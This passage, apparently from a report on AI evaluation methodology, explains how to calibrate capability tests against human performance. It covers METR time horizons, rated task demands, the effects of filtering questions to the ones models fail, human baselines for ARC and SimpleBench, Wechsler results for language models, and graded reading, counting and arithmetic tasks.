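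Fuller versions of the theory allow for guessing on multiple-choice questions and let some tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others. In any version, a perfect score puts no upper limit on a system's ability, because the fit keeps improving as the assumed ability rises.

### Hours of human work

METR, a research nonprofit, measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that professionals attempt most of the tasks, which mainly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task counts as one hour. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the data cover 228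 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's estimate.

METR then runs each AI model on the tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

This is close to item response theory, with α as the model's ability and the logarithm of human time as the task's difficulty. Each doubling of human time lowers the logarithm of the odds by β. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. If a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.7, its chance of success is about 33 percent on a two-hour task and 20 percent on a four-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is about 15 minutes.

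The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how much of it there is or how long the model takes. A model typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The last figure had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Opus could do some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit. METR (2026) had enlarged its task set in January, but few of the tasks were beyond the newest models, and by May it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.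 METR's update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

A tenfold increase in the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They also plotted each model's rescaled ability without converting it to minutes, and got almost exactly METR's chart. So the chart seems to track ability well,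 even though some of its labels in minutes are misleading.

The horizons are also less certain than the trend. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modeling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. Accounting for failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

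Human time also leaves out a lot of what makes a task hard for a machine. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length separates the tasks it can do from those it can't. GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes doesn't show this split, since it suggests an even chance on tasks of around that length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In October, the company's coding agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The gap between kinds of work was far larger, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

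### Rated mental demands

A test-maker can try to capture those differences by rating each task on several scales. Simpson and Twardy describe an early version for people, in which a company called NTI had experts rate its tests against 18 mental functions, such as working memory and spatial visualization. NTI's software then used the ratings to choose a set of tests that matched the demands of a particular job.

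ADeLe, a method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, rates individual questions for language models on 18 scales. The scales cover abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and extra sources of difficulty such as length. Written descriptions define the levels on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 and above, and a language model reads each question and assigns the ratings. The LEMON task would presumably rate low on every kind of specialist knowledge and higher on attention. Zhou and colleagues rated about 16,000 questions from 20 existing tests and used them to profile 15 language models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which its chance of success falls to one half.

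An ability defined this way depends less on which questions are in the test. Burnell, Burden and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds in 50 of 100 navigation trials. If a tester adds 1,000 trials with the reward right in front of the agent, its success rate could rise to 95 percent, though it is no better at navigating. The difficulty at which it starts to fail would stay the same.

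A difficulty rating is only an opinion until someone shows that machines succeed less often as the rating rises. Raters can also miss what makes a question hard for a machine, such as having to spell out a word. How well a 3 for reasoning matches a 3 for knowledge depends on the written descriptions of those levels.

For narrow abilities like reading and addition, the best of the four methods is usually a dial, meaning a setting that adjusts the difficulty, because it takes little work and the test-maker knows exactly what changed. For long pieces of work, the time a person needs is a more useful measure, because no dial can turn a small software bug into a week-long project. Ratings are most useful for sorting large collections of existing questions. School grades are easy to explain to the public but make a poor scale.

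### When people and machines disagree about what is hard

The order of difficulty of the tasks in a battery may be different for a machine than for people. System B in the invented battery scored 9, 20, 18 and 13 out of 20 on levels 1 to 4, with a pass mark of 18. Its "level reached" could be reported as 3, the highest level it passed, or as 0, because it failed level 1. A user who heard only "level 3" would wrongly assume that B can read a sign.

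Item response theory can hide this problem, because in its simplest form the estimate of ability depends only on how many tasks a system gets right. The system that got two of four tasks right has an estimated ability of 0.5 whether it solved the two easiest or the two hardest. The formula also gives the probability of each pattern of results. At that ability, the probability of solving just the two easiest tasks is about 33 percent, and that of solving just the two hardest is 0.08 percent. If a system keeps solving the harder tasks and failing the easier ones, the order of difficulty is wrong for that system.

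Burnell, Burden and colleagues use a simpler check that works for any set of levels. They rank the levels by success rate and correlate that ranking with the ideal one, in which success falls at every step. A result of 1 means perfect agreement. System A, with scores of 20, 20, 14 and 6, gets 0.95, while B gets −0.2. Four levels are too few for a precise figure, but A and B clearly differ. In the virtual arena, Sparklemotion and another agent, Juohmaru, had similar overall success rates. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, while Sparklemotion's successes followed no clear pattern, so it makes sense to quote a level only for Juohmaru.

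B's reversal occurs only because the battery mixes abilities, so scoring each ability on its own scale would remove it. A reversal within one ability is more interesting. If a system adds eight-digit numbers correctly but keeps failing on three-digit ones, developers should look for a fault they would not have expected from the usual order.

In either case, the test-maker should publish the success rate at every level and point out any level where the system does worse than at a harder one. If readers need a single figure, the safest is the highest level the system passed without failing an easier one. Reordering the levels to fit one model's results would make them look tidier, but the next model might need a different order, and the levels would no longer show how a system compares with people.

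### Keeping only the tasks that models fail

Some test-makers define "hard" as whatever current models get wrong. They write many candidate tasks, try them on one or more models, and throw away those the models can do. This guarantees a difficult test, but it also lowers the first scores.

Suppose a model tries 1,000 candidate questions. It always gets 400 right, always gets 400 wrong, and gets the other 200 right half the time, so its true score is 50 percent. The test-maker runs the model once and keeps only the questions it misses, which are the 400 it can't do and about 100 of the uncertain ones. When the model takes the finished test, it gets about 50 of the 500 questions right, so its score drops from 50 to about 10 percent even though the model hasn't changed.

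A second model that was just as good overall but had unrelated strengths would still score about 50 percent on the finished test and look five times better than the first. Real models share many weaknesses, so the gap would be smaller, but the filter still puts the models it uses at a disadvantage.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that Phan and colleagues published in 2025, used a filter like this. Its organizers tested each submitted question on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed it. Leading models scored below 10 percent at launch, which Phan and colleagues acknowledge was partly by design. Those scores show that experts could find plenty of questions the models couldn't answer, but not what share of expert questions in general was beyond the models, because the filter had removed the ones they could answer. Humanity's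 First Exam applied a milder filter at the easy end.

Filtering also increases the share of questions with errors. If 20 of the 1,000 candidate questions had a wrong official answer, the model would almost always be marked wrong on them, so nearly all 20 would stay in the test and their share would double from 2 to 4 percent. A level made up of the questions that remain mixes problems that are hard for everyone with trick wording, errors and problems that are hard specifically for the models used to filter.

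A test-maker can avoid these problems by setting difficulty with an adjustable task parameter or with human results before running any model. Those who filter questions should publish how many they removed and test the same models on a random sample of the unfiltered questions. In the example above, that sample would give a score of about 50 percent, compared with 10 percent on the filtered questions.

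## Measuring what people can do on the same tasks

To set difficulty by human results, a test-maker first has to measure each task's human viability, the share of people who succeed at it. If everyone in the sample tries every task in a level, the average viability of those tasks is the human reference score for the level.

A task can be possible for people even though many of them fail it. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people on puzzles from ARC, a set of 800 colored-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. At least one person solved 790 of the 800 puzzles (99 percent) within three attempts, but about ten people tried each puzzle, so one success in ten was enough for it to count. The average success rate was only 76.2 percent on the easier half and 64.2 percent on the harder half.

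### Calibrating a task, step by step

For the photos of printed words at level 1 of the invented battery, the team first has to decide whose ability it wants to measure. If it plans to make claims about adults, it needs a sample that resembles adults in general. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, rule out members of the research team as participants and recommend a small pilot to check that people understand the instructions and that the equipment works. They mention a study that claimed a program had beaten people at classifying images but compared it with only one human annotator.

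People should then get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine, because small differences can reverse a result. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) reran a study that had found people much better than language models at questions about short, confusing passages. A typical passage describes who kissed whom, and the question is whether anyone kissed Mary. Of 120 people, half could reread the passage while answering and got 85.2 percent right. The other half saw the question only after the passage had disappeared and got 73.0 percent. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 81 percent, so people outscored it only when they could reread the passage.

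Goldberg and colleagues consider the version without rereading more natural, since people normally reread only when they have failed to understand. It may be the better test of human comprehension, but the version with rereading is a fairer comparison with GPT-4, because the model can refer back to the passage throughout.

People and machines must also be compared on the same number of attempts. On the harder ARC puzzles, people's success rate was 47.8 percent after one attempt, 60.2 percent after two and 64.2 percent after three, so the baseline for a machine that gets one attempt should be 47.8 percent.

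The time limit can also determine whether people or a model score higher. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether an AI agent can replicate a machine-learning paper. OpenAI's o1 was ahead of human experts in the early hours, but the experts overtook it after 24 hours. When a task isn't meant to measure speed, such as reading a sign in a photo, the team can time the slowest careful reader in the pilot and allow about twice that long.

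The team then records the share of people who succeed, but this is complicated by people who quit. Of the 946 people who started on the harder ARC puzzles, 242 did not finish their set of five. LeGris and colleagues estimated that the success rate would have been 55.9 percent if those people had failed every puzzle they skipped and 68.9 percent if they had solved them all. They consider both extremes unrealistic, but the 13-point gap shows that dropouts can make the success rate uncertain.

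Inattentive participants are another problem, especially online. Cowley and colleagues recommend mixing in a few questions with obvious answers and dropping participants who miss them. But if an easy level consists of reading obvious signs, dropping everyone who misreads one will push viability toward 100 percent, whatever people can do. The checks should therefore differ from the test questions, such as an instruction to press a certain key, and the team should set the rule for dropping people before it sees any results.

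Human errors also help to find bad questions. If 40 people in 100 type CAFE for a sign that reads CAFÉ, and the answer key rejects it, the key is wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of 200 Dutch word puzzles, still had seven puzzles with unlisted correct answers after manual checks, and its creators found them only when they went through the errors. The nine native speakers they recruited made three attempts per puzzle, and 43 of the 200 went unsolved. Those puzzles could be hard or have poor clues, and someone has to look at each one to tell.

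The last step is to set the pass mark. In the invented battery it is 18 out of 20 on every level, which is much harder for adults to reach on some levels than on others. The table assumes that every adult has the same chance of success on each task in a level.

| Level | Adults' average | Share of adults scoring 18 or more | Highest mark that at least 90% of adults reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
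| 1. Read a word | 19.8 | 99.9% | 19 |
| 2. Add | 19.0 | 92% | 18 |
| 3. Follow a rule | 18.4 | 79% | 17 |
| 4. Complete an analogy | 15.6 | 15% | 13 |

At level 4, a pass mark of 18 would fail 85 percent of adults. If "pass" means "does this as well as nearly all adults", the marks in the last column are better, and system B, which scored 13 on the analogies, would pass level 4. Adults differ from one another more than the table assumes, so a team should set the marks from the scores it collected. A user may also need a stricter mark than people can meet. A program that misreads 5 percent of a million price labels makes 50,000 errors, which is too many even if a tired clerk would have the same error rate.

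Readers can judge a human baseline only if the test-maker publishes how it was measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, recommends that developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any difference between the human test and the model's, and explain why if they have no human results.

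### Why easy tasks make better fixed points

A reference point has to stay the same when someone else measures it. Easy tasks meet this requirement well, partly because nobody disputes the answers. Anyone who can see the photo can check that the sign says BAKERY. By contrast, linguists count the sentence "Fish fishermen catch eat worms" as grammatical (the fish that fishermen catch eat worms), but Goldberg and colleagues' 120 participants gave it an average rating of 2.2 out of 7, well on the ungrammatical side. A model that agreed with the linguists would score well or badly depending on whose answer the test-maker used.

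Disputed answers are common in widely used tests. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) had 117 people answer questions from nine existing AI tests of social and commonsense judgment. People agreed with the official answers only 69.7 percent of the time. On one test, which involves telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, agreement was 45 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance. Ying and colleagues deliberately picked subjective material, so these figures are weak evidence about AI tests in general. Still, even a short, familiar task that requires no specialist knowledge can be a poor reference point.

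Easy tasks also need fewer people for a precise estimate. If 97 of 100 people read a sign correctly, the 95 percent range for the true share runs from about 92 to 99 percent. If 60 of 100 solve a puzzle, the range is more than twice as wide, from about 50 to 69 percent. Very small groups are still unreliable. If only 74 percent of adults can do a task, there is about a one-in-twenty chance that all ten people in a group will solve it (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). To be 95 percent confident that at least 97 percent of adults can do a task, a team needs about a hundred successes in a row.

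The results also depend less on who is in the sample when almost everyone can do the task. Suppose 99 percent of graduates and 96 percent of other adults can read a sign. Raising the share of graduates in the sample from half to four-fifths raises the score only from 97.5 to 98.4 percent. But if 70 percent of lawyers and 5 percent of everyone else can answer a law question, the same increase in the share of lawyers raises the score from 37.5 to 57 percent.

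Even if only experts are tested, someone still has to decide who counts as one. PaperBench used eight people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in machine learning. They worked on four papers, each person on a paper they felt most confident about replicating, and the "expert" score for a paper was the best of three independent attempts. Each choice is defensible, and together they make for a high baseline. Another team could report a much lower expert score by averaging the attempts of people who didn't choose their paper. Testing ordinary people doesn't help rank such tasks either. If none of a hundred adults can do either of two tasks, both have a measured viability of zero, even if one takes an expert an hour and the other a month.

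Easy tasks cannot show how people and machines differ at the highest levels of ability. A task that is easy for people is also not necessarily easy for a machine. Davis points out in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* that the careful calibration of human exams doesn't apply to a machine that takes them.

### Eyesight, language, attention and age

A task's viability depends on the conditions and the group of people tested, and some people can't do even the easiest task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, whether someone can read a blurred photo on a phone depends on the phone and their glasses as well as their reading ability. Cowley and colleagues suggest asking participants what equipment they are using, or setting minimum requirements for it. For the photos, the team could add a short eyesight check and report viability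 both with and without the people who fail it.

Reading a street sign in English also tests a person's knowledge of English. The Shared Word used only native speakers, which was sensible for puzzles about Dutch words, but a street-sign test that did the same would not show how well a city's residents as a whole read its signs. People also lose attention over a long session, while a model processes its thousandth photo the same way as its first. Short sessions with the tasks in random order keep tiredness from affecting the same few tasks every time.

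Online samples also tend to underrepresent older people. Participants in the ARC study ranged in age from 18 to 77, but the average was about 40 with a standard deviation of 10 years, so few can have been over 65. This probably inflates the human score on tasks that involve grid puzzles or small print.

In Google DeepMind's proposal, Burnell and colleagues limit their human sample to adults with at least an upper secondary education, because many real-world tasks rely on knowledge that people acquire through schooling and have fully developed only as adults. That is a reasonable standard for a system meant to do such tasks, but a system at the median of this group would be above the median of all adults on anything that schooling improves.

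Ranking a system by percentile, as they propose, works well when people's scores are spread out but badly when almost everyone scores near the maximum. On the twenty photos, an average of 19.8 could mean that 82 adults in a hundred get all of them right, 17 miss one and one person misses two. A perfect system would then outperform only 18 percent of people, and misreading a single blurred sign would lower that to 1 percent. A pass mark is more informative for easy levels, and percentiles are better kept for tests that also include tasks near the limit of what people can do.

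They use the 99th percentile as their top marker because of the same worry about extremes. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but it is hard to put an error range on a maximum. They want such a range around every estimate, and they name three sources of error: poor tasks, tasks that don't isolate the intended ability, and randomness in the system's answers. A small human sample is another source of error.

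### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench is a set of trick questions about space, time and social situations, written to be fairly easy for people but not for language models. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. English speakers could score 90 percent or more, according to an early Simple Bench page, but the site later adopted a figure of 83.7 percent, the average of nine people.

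For a long time the exact human score on SimpleBench hardly mattered, because every model scored below it. In November 2025 the closest was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 76.4 percent. Then Anthropic's Claude Fable reached 81.9 percent. By September 2026, Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's summary of the leaderboard, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5 percent. The SimpleBench site has since crossed out its claim that the nine people outperformed every model, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in its headline about everyday human reasoning.

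How much can nine people establish? Suppose their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the average is that spread divided by the square root of the number of people:

10 / √9 ≈ 3.3 points

With a sample this small, the 95 percent range extends about 2.3 standard errors (7.7 points) in each direction, compared with 1.96 standard errors for large samples. The human average could plausibly be anywhere from 76 to 91 percent.

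The assumed spread is realistic. Tabbit reports that each person answered 25 randomly chosen questions. If someone had an 83.7 percent chance of answering each question correctly, their score would vary by about 7 points between sets of 25 by luck alone, and real differences between people add to the spread.

On these assumptions, GPT-5 Pro's score of 61.6 percent in November 2025 was clearly below the human average. Claude Fable's 81.9 percent was not clearly below it, so the site's claim was already uncertain before it came down. The opposite claim is also uncertain, because Fable 5.1's 86.6 percent is within the same range. Testing about a hundred people would narrow the range to 2 points either way and would probably settle the question for the people sampled. Tabbit describes them as native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics.

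A bigger sample would also make it possible to identify questions that confuse everybody. Nine people answering 25 questions each give 225 answers, about one per question. That is enough for a rough average but not for judging whether any single question works.

The spread of scores matters as much as the number of people. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), 126 people each tried 20 Japanese riddles and averaged 52.9 percent, with a 95 percent range of 46.6 to 59.2. That range is nearly as wide as the one for SimpleBench, even though fourteen times as many people took part, and it implies a standard deviation of about 36 points. Scores bunched at 0 and 20 out of 20, so the average describes hardly anyone, and a model that scored 53 percent would resemble neither of the two large groups. On the photos at level 1, the standard deviation would be about 2 points, so even nine people would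 be enough to estimate the average to within 2 points, provided that the sample didn't miss a group that can't read the signs at all.

### Language models on an adult intelligence test

Established intelligence tests come with carefully collected human results. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) used this in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* by adapting eleven parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale for six models, all from 2024 or earlier. They turned the questions into text or image prompts, and trained clinical psychologists scored the answers. They left out the parts that require drawing or handling objects, so they could not score processing speed. The table gives each model's percentile among people.

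| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99 | >99.9 | <0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | >99.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82 | 99.5 | <0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99.7 | 99.9 | <0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99 | >99.9 | <0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.9 | 99.9 | 10 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues summarize the results as verbal and memory scores above the 98th percentile and perceptual scores below the 1st, but two models were exceptions. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored at the 82nd percentile on the verbal part because it did badly on vocabulary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 10th percentile in perceptual reasoning and matched the average person on puzzles about balancing shapes on scales. All six models scored at the 0.1 percentile on finding the missing part of a picture.

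The three columns are not equally trustworthy. In the standard memory test, a person hears a string of digits once and has to repeat it, but a model that receives the digits in its prompt can look back at them. Ranking the model above the 99.9th percentile therefore compares copying with remembering, a more extreme form of the rereading problem. The perceptual scores are harder to dismiss because both the person and the model can refer to the picture as they answer, but a poor score might still reflect trouble processing the image rather than reasoning about it.

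The memory scores had also run out of room, since the Wechsler strings stop at eight or nine items. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore built the AIQ Benchmark, with nine subtests and 428 questions that continue far beyond human limits. Its longest strings have 1,600 items. One subtest describes balanced scales in words: if three triangles balance three crosses, what balances one triangle? Another shows puzzles with the same mathematical structure as pictures. They ran it on several generations of Gemini and OpenAI models. These are some of the Gemini results, in percent correct:

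| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversing a string of digits | 38.9 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Scale puzzles in words | 46.2 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Scale puzzles in pictures | 30.8 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 28.9 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Finding what is missing in a picture | 53.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues infer from the slower progress on pictures that the models' architecture favors language and that scaling alone may not fix this. The 20-point gap between the two kinds of scale puzzle in the middle column supports them, but the gap is gone in the last column. They also call progress on organizing what is in a picture largely stagnant, yet the score for finding the missing part rose by 16 points between the last two models in the table. The size of that rise is uncertain because there were only 49 questions,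 but a weakness that shrinks this quickly is poor evidence of a fundamental limit.

The AIQ also cannot show how far the newest model is from people, because its norms come from models and it has no human reference score. A score of 79.6 percent for spotting what is missing in these pictures is a serious weakness if 97 percent of adults can do it, but a good result if only 70 percent can. The AIQ can track progress from one generation of models to the next, though not for much longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100 percent on all four memory subtests, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues expect to need new questions and norms.

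### How closely a machine should match people

So far, "as good as people" has meant getting as many right answers. Mueller's standards of competence, resemblance and verisimilitude are three of five grades of likeness, each of which sets a different requirement using the same human data. Suppose 100 adults complete the analogy "ABC becomes ABD, so PQR becomes what?" and 78 answer PQS, 12 answer PQD and 10 give other answers.

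- Competence: the system usually answers PQS, as most people do.
- Domination: it does better than people.
- Resemblance: it finds the same analogies hard as people do, and when it goes wrong it tends to give answers like PQD.
- Verisimilitude: nobody could tell its answer sheet from the hundred human ones.
- Distributional: over many runs its answers have the same spread as people's, with about 78 percent PQS and 12 percent PQD.

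The last two are easy to confuse. A system that always answers PQS could pass for one person on this question, since 78 of the hundred people gave that answer, but a hundred copies of it could not pass for the whole group, because the other 22 did not.

Competence is the right standard for a tool, such as a program that adds prices. Domination matters when a machine must outperform people to be worth using, or when a developer wants to claim that it outperforms them. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96 percent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games.

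Researchers who want to know whether a system works as a mind does can check whether it behaves as people do. In one of Mueller's tests, an agent points at targets of different sizes. People take longer when the target is small or far away, a regular pattern called Fitts's law, and an agent with human-like control of movement should show the same pattern. Matching people's accuracy is weaker evidence. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared 100 people with language models on real and imitation riddles. It found that people leaned toward literal reasoning and the models toward inventive reasoning, and that the models changed their approach less from one question to the next.

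Mueller recommends verisimilitude for a machine that replaces a human teammate or opponent in training, since a pilot who practices against a flawless enemy learns the wrong lessons. He says it could also help predict how a person would behave in a particular situation. Predicting what a whole population will do requires the distributional grade, because if every simulated voter gave the most common answer, the survey would predict a unanimous election. Ying and colleagues add questions with no correct answer, such as whether a joke is funny or an act is permissible. Using a single official answer for these questions ignores the disagreement that a good model of people should reproduce. They exempt fields like mathematical proof, where copying human errors may do harm.

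The distributional grade is hard to meet. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), AI agents took the place of participants in published psychology experiments. They sometimes missed or reversed the effect that people had shown, and sometimes got its direction right but its size wrong. Nearly all the original participants were university students, mostly from the United States, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, so even a perfect match would only show that an agent is a good model of those students.

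Competence is enough for the lower levels of a battery, and it is the easiest grade to test because it requires only the share of people who succeed. The other human-like grades require people's errors, timing or full range of answers. A team that may later want to study resemblance should still save every answer and response time when it tests people, because it can't recover them from a percentage.

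## The easy levels: reading, counting and arithmetic

The lowest levels of a battery are simple to write, because almost any adult can check the answers, but scoring them takes more care. Today's AI systems get most easy tasks right most of the time, so a tester learns little from one run of twenty tasks. Differences between systems appear when the tester repeats the same tasks and counts the errors.

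### Reading text in pictures

For nearly two decades, websites asked visitors to read distorted text to show that they were human. The search engine AltaVista started doing this in 1997 for anyone submitting a web address, because programs were flooding it with submissions. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Manuel Blum and Luis von Ahn, built a similar test for Yahoo in 2000 and named it the CAPTCHA, for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart".

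In *Designing Human Friendly Human Interaction Proofs* (2005), Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues at Microsoft wrote that at least 90 percent of people should pass a CAPTCHA, and that a program should pass no more than once in 10,000 tries.

Programs were already well past that limit. In *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), Mori and Malik described a program that read 92 percent of Yahoo's one-word puzzles. It also solved 33 percent of a harder type, in which the visitor had to name three words in a jumble of overlapping words. Chellapilla's group then found that programs were at least as good as people at recognizing single distorted letters. People were still better at seeing where one letter ended and the next began, so designers crowded the letters together. That advantage lasted until about 2014. That year, Goodfellow and colleagues at Google reported in *Multi-digit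 Number Recognition from Street View Imagery* that their neural network read 99.8 percent of the hardest text puzzles in Google's reCAPTCHA service. In December, Google introduced a checkbox that let many visitors skip the text.

Meanwhile, people were struggling with CAPTCHAs. In *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, Bursztein and colleagues (2010) gave each image puzzle to three people, and all three typed the same answer only 71 percent of the time. Adding distortion mostly keeps out people once programs can read distorted text better than people can.

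This history shows why "machines can read" is an ambiguous claim. Mori and Malik's 33 percent success rate was enough to defeat the harder puzzle, because a program that fails can try again. The same program would fail a reading level in a battery, and nobody would want it to read medicine labels. For the roughly eleven years between that result and Goodfellow's, whether a program could read such text depended on whether one success was enough.

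A reading level should start with undistorted text. A task generator can print a word on a picture of a sign and vary the letter height, contrast and viewing angle one at a time. The team tests each setting on people and keeps those nearly everyone can read. People and machines should see the picture at the same resolution. Some systems shrink large pictures before processing them, so letters 20 pixels high might be only 5 pixels high when they reach the model. A failure would then reflect a limit of the image processing rather than of the model's reading ability.

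A model can also answer BAKERY because it recognized the loaves in the window, without reading the sign. Some signs should therefore not match their surroundings, such as a BAKERY sign over a shoe shop. Misspelled signs (BAKREY) are a stricter check, but people also correct misspellings without noticing. The team therefore has to measure how many people copy the signs accurately before counting the machine's corrections as errors.

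A reading score also depends on whether it counts characters or whole strings. If a system gets 99 percent of characters right and its errors are independent, it gets only about 90 percent of ten-letter words right (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). That might be good enough for shop signs, but a single wrong character makes a serial number useless, so tests on serial numbers should score the share of complete strings that match.

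### Counting

People can see at a glance that there are three mugs on a table. Beyond about four objects they have to count, and they start making mistakes when there are many objects or the objects overlap. A graded counting test can get harder in the same way, starting with three separate mugs, then nine in rows, then nine in a heap. The next level might be to count only the mugs with handles on the left.

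That last step adds a condition, so it should come with a control. In one example from Humanity's First Exam, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in the foreground with no steam (four). A wrong answer could come from miscounting, including a background mug or missing a wisp of steam. Kelly and colleagues intended each starting prompt to test one sub-ability, but this one seems to need at least three. A tester could separate these abilities by also asking how many mugs there are in all and whether one particular mug is steaming.

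For a language model, counting letters is a different skill from counting objects, because the model receives text in chunks, not letter by letter. In 2024, chatbots became notorious for saying that "strawberry" has two r's instead of three. A battery should test the two skills separately, because a developer would fix their failures in different parts of the system.

### An arithmetic ladder

For arithmetic, a test-maker can vary the number of digits, the amount of carrying and the operation.

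| Step | Example | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52 + 36 = 88 | Two digits, no carrying |
| 2 | 58 + 36 = 94 | One carry |
| 3 | 478 + 356 = 834 | Three digits, two carries |
| 4 | 5,003 − 1,678 = 3,325 | Borrowing across zeros |
| 5 | 47 × 86 = 4,042 | Multiplication |
| 6 | (38 + 47) × 6 − 129 = 381 | Several operations in the right order |

The number of digits alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Adding 4,444 and 5,555 requires no carrying, while adding 4,445 and 5,555 requires four carries. A generator should therefore fix the number of carries as well as the number of digits, and run each operation at several lengths. Otherwise it will be unclear whether a system that fails step 5 has trouble with multiplication or just with long calculations.

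Early language models were much less accurate at arithmetic when the numbers had more digits. In *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-3 some solved problems, then tested it on sets of 2,000 random ones. It got every two-digit addition right, but only about 80 percent of three-digit ones, a quarter of four-digit ones and 9 percent of five-digit ones. On two-digit multiplication it scored 29 percent. Some of its wrong answers were those a child would get by forgetting to carry the 1. Dziri and colleagues found in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right.

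Current models are far beyond this level. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (The Korea Times, November 2026) describes a reporter's test of AI systems on South Korea's university entrance exam. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 46 mathematics questions and all 28 English reading questions correctly, by its own estimate in under five minutes. The free version of ChatGPT got all the reading questions right but only 32 of the mathematics questions. Of its other 14 answers, two were wrong and 12 were ones it had marked as unconfirmed. Counting all 14 together would hide the fact that the system usually flagged answers it couldn't confirm, which is very useful to users.

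Claude also ran code on two of the questions to list every possible combination and check its answers. Students taking the exam are not allowed to use even a calculator. On a test of addition, that difference would decide the result, so the rules have to be the same for people and machines.

| Condition | A person may use | A model may use | What the score mostly reflects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
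| Mental | Nothing | Nothing, and gives only the answer | Recall and quick calculation |
| Written | Pencil and paper | Written steps before the answer | Carrying out a method |
| Calculator | A calculator | Code | Picking the operation and copying the numbers |

The written condition is the most useful default because many current models work through a problem in text before they answer, and the tester can't always turn this off. The calculator condition is also worth running, since people will use these systems with tools, but its results need a separate column. A tester should check the record of what the system did, because some products run code without indicating it in the answer.

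*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 text questions from Zhou and colleagues that covers simple numeracy, rearranging letters, geography, science and reworking information. For each question, the set records how hard people thought it was and how many answered correctly. The 189 participants, aged 19 to 78, lived in the United States and Britain, but the data give only totals, so their results can't be compared by age. Each question comes in 27 wordings, so a tester can check whether a model that can add 58 and 36 can still do it when the numbers appear in a sentence about apples.

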